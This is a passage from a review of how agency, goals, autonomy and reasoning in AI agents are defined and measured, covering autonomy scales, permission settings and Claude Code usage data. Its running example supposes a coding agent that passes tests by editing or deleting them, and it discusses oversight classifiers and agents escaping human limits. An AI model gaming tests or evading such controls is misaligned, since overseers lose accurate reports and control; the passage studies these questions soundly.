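All three methods require the observer to choose something first, whether a list of goals, a set of variables or a boundary around the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable because each of four conditions for agency, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, depends on a prior choice. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

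The first condition is that an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the world, depending on the activity. The coding agent raises the same difficulty, since one could draw the boundary around the model alone or include the harness and its saved notes.

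An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test for this depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the real goal, the test will label the causes of that goal as goals. An agent seeking the programmer's approval, which it gets by passing tests, could therefore appear to have passing tests as its goal.

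The third condition is a goal. Abel and colleagues argue that every system with outputs can be described as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer can't identify the reward from behaviour alone. The observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which attributions are meaningful.

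Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour. Whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes the observer regards as relevant. One that responds differently to different inputs may seem adaptive, but it is also a fixed function that always gives the same response to the same input.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure are weak. For example, they object that random and optimal behaviour look the same when a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, or in one with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. But every policy achieves the same result in these cases, so the score is zero, which seems right when behaviour can't provide any evidence.

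Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it might want it now or later. We could keep adding or removing such conditions, with no obvious place to stop. They also consider two mice that each respond to what the other is likely to do. Predicting one mouse then involves modelling its model of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is an obstacle to measurement, but a quantity can exist even if it is hard to calculate.

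Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect to find goals by looking inside systems. Different systems could implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They accept that its design may partly explain this result. Networks that sort points into two groups are also very different from agents that act.

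They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence without assuming that the agent has intentions.

### Agency as something people attribute

Many social scientists would not look for agency in the system. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social situations. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". The grammar of some languages gives researchers a record of whom speakers treat as an agent. A Samoan speaker, for example, can mark "the boy" differently when he throws a rock than when he falls.

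On this view, the useful question is when people start to treat an AI system as an agent. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which only some participants regarded a chatbot as an agent. They are especially interested in who benefits from the label. If a company persuades the public that its product acts on its own, people may blame the product instead of the company for harm.

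This is a good reason to be careful with the word, even if every technical measure worked perfectly. Showing that the coding agent was trying to pass the tests would not show that it, rather than the company or the programmer, should be held responsible for a broken login page. But studying attribution can't replace studying behaviour. Two programmers may disagree about whether the coding agent is "really" an agent and still make the same prediction about whether it will delete the next failing test. One of them may also change their mind about the label when nothing about the agent has changed.

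### Does "relative" mean "arbitrary"?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. That doesn't follow from the claim that agency is relative to a frame. A car's speed is also relative, and it may be zero relative to the car in the next lane. A police officer still has a good reason to measure it against the road, and having chosen the road, the officer can't choose the number. (The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work.)

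The broken thermostat is a similar case. Suppose someone rewires the heating so that the thermostat's usual signal now produces 15 degrees. If the thermostat were pursuing 20 degrees, it would change its signal. The experiment will show that it doesn't, because it is stuck. A working thermostat would compensate for an open window but not for a heater that has started cooling the room. Once the observer has specified the possible changes, it is a matter of fact which of them a system compensates for.

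Choosing the changes is itself a choice of frame, as Abel and colleagues could reply, but the observer's purpose restricts that choice. A programmer deciding whether to let the agent edit test files needs to know what it does when passing the tests and repairing the login page require different actions. Predictions based on a description that leaves out the login page will be worse in that case. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, although they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

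Different frames can also be compatible. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design for learning systems in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they will be. A detailed diagram of such a system shows the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate.

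Some questions about a system's goals may still have no answer. If a mouse would behave identically in every possible situation whether it wanted cheese in general or only food that smells like cheese, there is nothing further to discover on Dennett's approach. A philosopher who thinks goals are real internal states would disagree, since the mouse might represent one goal and not the other. Evidence from inside a system could help in such cases.

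### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both kinds of evidence in the same system. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model saw a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, moving one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times.

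The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more crowded. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features such as the goal usually being on the right.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how to use keys and doors.

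The researchers trained probes to read the model's internal activity. Given the activity just before the model began to reason and the coordinates of a square, each probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probe was right for up to about 75% of squares, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting map usually marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring squares and identified walls poorly. Accuracy dropped to 60% after the model had reasoned.

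Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal according to the map, and the best moves on the map matched those on the real grid 83.9% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but relying on an inaccurate map. In the most maze-like grids, this figure was only 37.4%.

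That is some of the best evidence in the study for a goal, because an observer who saw only the behaviour would have counted those moves as evidence against one. It is not conclusive, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some of the matches will be coincidences. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right on the real grid, so many of the map's errors probably came from the probe rather than the model.

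Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Using activity from after reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activity from before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, predictions were more accurate using activity from before reasoning, but the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

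The behavioural and internal evidence therefore agreed in several respects. The model behaved as if it were aiming for the goal square, and its activity contained the approximate location of that square. In larger grids, the model made more mistakes and the probes located the agent and the goal less precisely.

It is less clear whether the model used the information the probes found. The researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once changed the move, but doing that where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid.

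The researchers trained the probes to recognise agents, goals, walls and open squares, so the probes also provide no evidence about whether the model represented the useless keys as things to reach.

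## What is autonomy, and how can it be measured?

A programmer may never find out whether the coding agent's goal is a working login page or only passing tests, but still has to decide how much it may do without asking. That is a decision about the agent's autonomy. Autonomy should be easier to measure than goals, since approvals, interruptions and running times all leave records, but people use the word for at least three different things.

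### Three senses of autonomy

An agent can be autonomous because nobody controls it, because it works without help, as an experienced mechanic does, or because it sets its own goals. The working definition uses the first sense.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, borrow names for the first two senses from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative freedom is freedom from certain external constraints, and positive freedom, as they describe it, is the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. (Berlin himself used "positive" freedom to mean being one's own master, which is closer to the third sense.) Their own definition of autonomy, "the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control", combines elements of both.

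A coding agent can be free from control without being able to work unaided, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that has been granted every permission may still need the programmer's help to find a bug in auth.ts. A better agent in manual mode could finish the repair alone, but has to wait for approval.

People decide how much freedom from control current agents have, and can give them a great deal. Agents' ability to work without help is growing but uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running a trained model).

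AI systems have little of the third kind of autonomy, the ability to set their own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat this ability as part of goal complexity, which they score separately from autonomy. Only a system at the top of the goal complexity scale can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way", and none of the four systems they scored reached that level.

Agents settle goals that people leave vague. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and Claude made the other 30%. People made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. If a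 programmer asks for passing tests without saying whether the tests may change, the agent has to decide. The agent is still far from setting its own goals, because the programmer's request started the work and the programmer can overrule the result.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concerns freedom from control. It has five levels, each named after the role that the user plays. Applied to the failing test, they look like this:

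| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer runs the tests, reads the code and decides what to try. The agent explains an error or drafts a line on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two agree on a plan and divide the work. The programmer might rewrite the password check while the agent repairs the rest of the file. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the repair, but asks for the programmer's views along the way, for instance on how the page should treat an expired password. |
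| 4 | Approver | The agent makes these choices itself. It returns only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential such as publishing the fix. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs and publishes the page without asking. The programmer can read the log and use an emergency off-switch. |

The levels also differ in what the programmer can do. At level 2, the programmer can take over the agent's part of the work and edit it directly. At level 3, the programmer may not be able to do that, so they send comments and the agent makes the changes. At level 4, the agent typically picks an answer and asks the programmer to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent would ask an open question.

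The name "approver" for the user's role at level 4 is a little misleading. A level 4 agent asks its user only about blockers and consequential actions, so Claude Code's manual mode, in which the programmer approves every edit, is not level 4. Feng, McDonald and Zhang say an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is. The manual-mode agent doesn't fit any level neatly, because it plans the repair like a level 3 agent but waits for permission like a level 1 agent.

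An agent's level of autonomy in practice also depends on whether the person overseeing it is paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are only a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configured level.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. They illustrate this with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels of autonomy, and is always asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user searches for reports and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent produces the whole report alone. On this view, better models make every level more useful without necessarily making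 the agent more autonomous.

A second contrast illustrates their distinction between autonomy and agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs continuously in the background and processes large numbers of calculations unsupervised, has more autonomy than one that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before it goes on. The second agent has more agency. A regulator could therefore limit agency by removing tools, or limit autonomy by requiring the agent to ask for feedback.

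Engineers can also vary the level of autonomy within a single product. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around models, describes autonomy as a setting in that software, or harness, which an operator can adjust for each task or tool. The harness might hold an action until a person approves it, let the agent act and show a person the result afterwards, or let the agent run until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation.

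An agent's autonomy is mostly, but not entirely, up to its developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy in use as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". For example, a developer may ship an agent that asks for approval before every command, and a user may then turn off those requests. Autonomy also depends on how readily the model stops to ask.

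Capability also comes back in when Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a test for autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a target, such as a certain share of tasks completed, and proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches the target, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user gives the kind of help that fits level 4, such as approvals and rejections.
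3. If it still falls short, the user becomes more involved in each new round, until the agent reaches the target.
4. The evaluator reads the log of the user's involvement and assigns a level.

A weak agent with full permission would get a low level on this test because it needs help, even though its design doesn't require it to ask for any. So the test largely measures the ability to manage without help, whereas the definition concerns how much involvement the designer intended. Reporting both would be informative. The same paper suggests that an independent body could use such evidence to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

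### Counting tasks, and separating capability from permission

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. A system's level, from 0 to 5, depends on how many tasks it can handle and how closely its principal (the person or people directing it) must watch it. At level 1, the system automates a single task. At level 2, it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At level 3, it handles most tasks and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5, it does everything without oversight.

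ChatGPT-3.5 was rated level 2 because people had to start each task and check the output. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools were rated level 3, and a Waymo driverless car was rated level 4. AlphaGo chose every move in a game without oversight, but it was rated only level 3 because people had to start and end the games and deal with technical problems.

Measuring autonomy depends heavily on the list of tasks. For cars the list is fairly clear, because driving consists of tasks such as steering, braking and watching the road. Nobody has a similar list for a coding agent. The agent may do all of the work if the task is to repair the file auth.ts, but it does only a small part if the task is to keep a login page working for customers.

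The scale also mixes what a system can do with how much oversight it gets. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scale for each. It compares an AI agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's signature.

Their capability levels run from C1, a model or tool that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Some coding tools are at C3, where the system can complete a task that a person defines, and the most advanced are at C4, where it can plan an open-ended piece of work from a goal. The permission levels describe the person's part:

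- A1, "hands on": the person calls the agent for one small task at a time;
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice and the person acts on it;
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval or must be reversible or otherwise protected;
- A4, "mind on": the person sets goals and limits but doesn't supervise the steps;
- A5, "mind off": the person sets policies and the agent makes the decisions.

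An organisation using this scheme assesses capability first, and the result sets the highest permission level it may consider. It then looks for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, it redesigns the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems already in use. The first, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is rated C4 but runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The second answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because its answers are hard to check against the facts and a wrong decision about equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

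Separating the two scales makes it much clearer what an organisation has decided and why. The rule that capability limits permission is less convincing. The unattended calculator agent would probably be at C1, so the rule would limit it to A1, where a person must call it for every task. But it is safe to leave alone because it can do so little. The researchers write that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of limits doesn't allow this.

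*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives another scale, based on how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the program just prints what the model produces. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, the "fully autonomous agent" creates and runs new code.

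The coding agent comes out very differently on these scales. The table shows roughly where it would fall in manual mode and when working alone:

| What the scale is based on | Asks before every edit and command | Works alone |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) | Low | 4 of 5 |
| Tasks handled (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | About 3 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 |
| Capability (Zheng and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
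| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Control of the program (Mitchell and colleagues) | Highest | Highest |

An agent that can't change a line of code without the programmer's permission has low autonomy on one scale and full autonomy on another. If the programmer changes the permission setting, the agent's rating changes only on the scales based on user role and permission, so those scales measure freedom from control. A buyer learns very little from a claim that a product has "level 4 autonomy" without knowing which scale was used.

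### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They considered how each would change as a model gained more control.

Some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can help with more things. But they found that errors also compound over several steps, and that risks to privacy, safety and security rise as autonomy increases. Actions that are safe individually may be harmful in combination. They regard the top level as a special case for security. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block a dangerous action in advance. At the top level, the agent writes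 its own code, so it could cause a breach that no developer foresaw or get around a limit that a person had set.

Mitchell and colleagues support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance.

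Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may usually outweigh the benefits, but they describe two exceptions. If the information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. If the agent works in a simulation or another closed environment, its mistakes can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise oppose full autonomy except for systems that are contained, reliably aligned with human aims and limited in what they can do.

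According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can't approve each action once agents carry out long and complex sequences. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, with fewer approvals for agents that have proven reliable. This policy is reasonable for mistakes common enough to show up in a trial period, but it is weaker against rare disasters, since an agent could repair a thousand files without incident and then delete a customer database.

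Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy inconsistently. The text of their paper describes fully autonomous agents as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels leaves out that condition. By the table's definition, ordinary coding agents are fully autonomous, even one that waits for approval before it runs anything, so the paper's argument against full autonomy applies to them too. The argument is far more persuasive with the condition included, because it then applies only to agents that have escaped human limits or never had any. That version supports keeping the power to restrict and stop an agent, but it doesn't show that a person should approve every step.

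Two of the same researchers have since become more doubtful about current human control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who use agents for a long time lose the skills and attention needed to oversee them. If so, keeping a person involved is necessary but won't be enough unless developers and employers also help that person stay alert and keep up their skills.

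### Scoring an agent's code

One way to measure autonomy is to read the program that runs the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues did this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) for software built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to one another. The method doesn't require running the agents, so it costs little and the agents can't cause harm during the test.

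They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact, meaning the consequences that the agent's actions could have:

- actions: whether the agent can only converse, can use a fixed set of tools, or can run any code;
- environment: whether it works under tight limits, inside a protected container, or with access to both the internet and the computer it runs on.

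The other three concern oversight:

- orchestration: whether the developer fixed the sequence of interactions between agents, limited its length, or left it without an end;
- human in the loop: whether the agents always consult a person, consult one only about when to stop, or never do;
- observability: whether users get explanations or a dashboard, whether there are only logs, or whether there is no record at all.

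Many of these scores depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, for instance, a developer can set the parameter for human input to "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen for autonomy. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven of the ten ran without human involvement. Developers usually kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that the people who write the defaults strongly influence how autonomous the agents are. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container.

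The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They agreed most on orchestration, at 0.67, and human involvement, at 0.65. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings.

A setting can also make an application look more closely supervised than it is. One agent may talk to the user while many others work behind it without any human input, so the person in the loop sees very little. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval, which their three-point scale can't show.

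The impact scores don't measure autonomy under the working definition. On Claude Code's manual setting, the coding agent would score high for actions, because it can run any command, but low for human involvement, because always asking for approval lowers that score. The unattended calculator agent would have the opposite scores. Both attributes matter for risk, but adding them together would hide the difference between these two agents. An agent's code also can't show how people handle its requests for approval.

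### Measuring autonomy in use

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of what people do, based on records from Claude Code and Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use Claude.

The study measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. It defined a "turn" as the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so one turn can include many passes through the harness's loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

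The rise was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that people were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. Over a similar period, from August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Turn length is a weak proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose two versions of the coding agent make the same edits to auth.ts without asking anyone. One takes 30 seconds, and the other takes two minutes because it uses a slower model. The second turn is four times as long, but both agents are equally free from control. Better models can shorten turns by working faster, and subagents can shorten them by dividing the work among several copies. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns. A change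 in the average could come from any of these, or from new users joining. Turn lengths are also hard to compare with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs.

The permission records are more direct evidence. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

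Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but so are other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input.

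Not every interruption is a form of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption may also come too late. A programmer can stop a long series of edits halfway through, but can't stop a file deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

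Claude also often limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. Anthropic notes that Claude may not have been stopping at the right moments.

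For the API, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each for autonomy and risk, from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with especially high autonomy or risk:

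| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Several of the most autonomous actions were dull and fairly harmless. Mitchell and colleagues claim that giving a system more control makes it riskier, which could still be true if people give agents the most freedom where mistakes matter least. A few groups of actions scored high on both autonomy and risk, including one that involved planting hidden code to steal access keys (8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk). Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were safety tests rather than real use.

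These scores are useful for comparing actions, but a single score means little. Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each number. It also saw only one tool call with its context, so it could miss, for example, a customer reviewing the agent's work later. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of that involvement as upper limits. They suggest that 73% of calls had a person in the loop in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible.

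### Later figures

Figures from later in 2026 show even more clearly why running time can mislead. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Vaughan (2026), in an article with the same title, reports from the paper that the median OpenAI worker ran Codex for 2.5 hours a day in June. At the 99th percentile, workers ran it for 71 hours a day, which is possible only because people run several agents at once. That total indicates how much work people delegate, but not how long any agent went without human input. Single runs can also be long. In an experiment that OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes, the agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

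Counting actions avoids the problem of speed. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Claude took an average of about 10 actions per user message, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 5 for novices at the task and 12 for experts. It was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about 8 when the user kept control of execution. But 10 actions could mean reading 10 files or deleting them, so a count also needs a description of what the agent did.

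Spending data suggest that people still start most of the work. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from the business-payments company Ramp to see when companies use AI. If agents were working around the clock, use should spread into the weekend. But Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. This is good evidence against agents that run all week without anyone starting them. Kharazian also concludes that employees supervise the work, but the data are weaker evidence for this, because an agent that someone starts in the morning may run for hours without anyone approving its actions.

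Users have also been removing approval steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier can block actions, and the harness returns to manual approval if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

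Auto mode makes the coding agent more autonomous by the working definition, because no person approves its steps. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily let the agent run more dangerous commands.

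## What counts as reasoning, and how can one tell that a model does it?

When a coding agent runs in auto mode, no person checks the conclusion behind an edit before the agent makes it. Suppose a test fails because the login page accepts expired passwords. The agent writes that line 40 of auth.ts compares the wrong dates, and then changes that line. It may have worked this out from the test output and the code, or it may have made a fix that is common in such files and added a plausible explanation. The programmer could see the same log in either case.

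Researchers use the word "reasoning" in many ways. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define it broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. They separate formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects that researchers increasingly apply the word to model output written in a step-by-step format, whatever process produced it.

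### Three standards

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three standards that a reasoner might have to meet:

- validity: the text that the system produces is a good argument, in which the conclusion follows from the premises;
- dependence: the steps produced the conclusion, so different steps would have led to a different one;
- taking: the system takes its premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion for that reason. The philosopher Paul Boghossian calls this the "taking condition".

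Suppose a shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Nadia buys four boxes and gives away nine pens, so she has 4 × 12 − 9 = 39 left. A system that has stored this question with its answer looks up 39, and a separate routine then writes out a valid calculation that ends in 39. The system fails the dependence standard, because it would have answered 39 even if the routine had written nonsense. A pupil who thinks that 4 × 12 is 46, and therefore answers 37, meets the standard despite the mistake, because the pupil's steps produced the answer.

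Small language models can also give right answers alongside useless steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments on models about the size of GPT-2, trained on grade-school maths problems with written solutions. In one version, the researchers swapped the solutions between unrelated problems before training. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds, although they never wrote a valid solution. Even models trained on proper solutions wrote invalid steps for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. Useful reasoning may still have occurred inside the models, as the researchers point out, but if so, the written steps did not record it.

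The taking condition is meant to exclude cases in which one thought merely triggers another. In Boghossian's example, a gloomy person thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, out of habit, thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought caused the second, but the person did not infer anything.

It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion consists of. If it is a further belief that they support it, the thinker seems to need another inference to apply that belief, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described a regress of this kind in 1895. If taking is only a disposition to follow a rule, a pocket calculator might do it too. Experiments on language models mostly concern validity and dependence. The working definition of reasoning, which refers to "steps that the conclusion depends on", requires only dependence.

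### Changing the problem

A researcher can test a model without looking inside it by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. There are several ways to do this with the pen problem:

- use a fresh problem, written after the model's training, so that the model cannot have stored the answer;
- change the names and numbers. Replacing Nadia with Omar should make no difference, while giving away ten pens should change the answer to 38;
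- add something irrelevant, for instance that three of the pens are blue;
- make the problem longer, with more purchases and more gifts, and see where the model starts to fail.

Højer proposes a way to put numbers on such tests. Let $\kappa(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model continues the text $x$ with $y$. If $t$ is a change that preserves the logic of the problem, such as a new name, the model's output should hardly change:

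$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. If $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule of logic, the model should nearly always produce it, so $\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$. A model that answers 39 with probability 0.95 for Nadia and 0.85 for Omar has an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.10 and, in the worse case, a $\delta$ of 0.15.

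Language models often fall short on such tests. Song and colleagues' survey describes models whose answers change when information is reordered, when a problem is reworded without changing its meaning, or when irrelevant details are added. New problems can also show when a model is relying on recall. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests that those were easier, but models did worse. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data.

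Passing these tests is good evidence that a model's answer depends on the right features of the question, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the steps the model wrote down.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted problems whose difficulty they could increase gradually. The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

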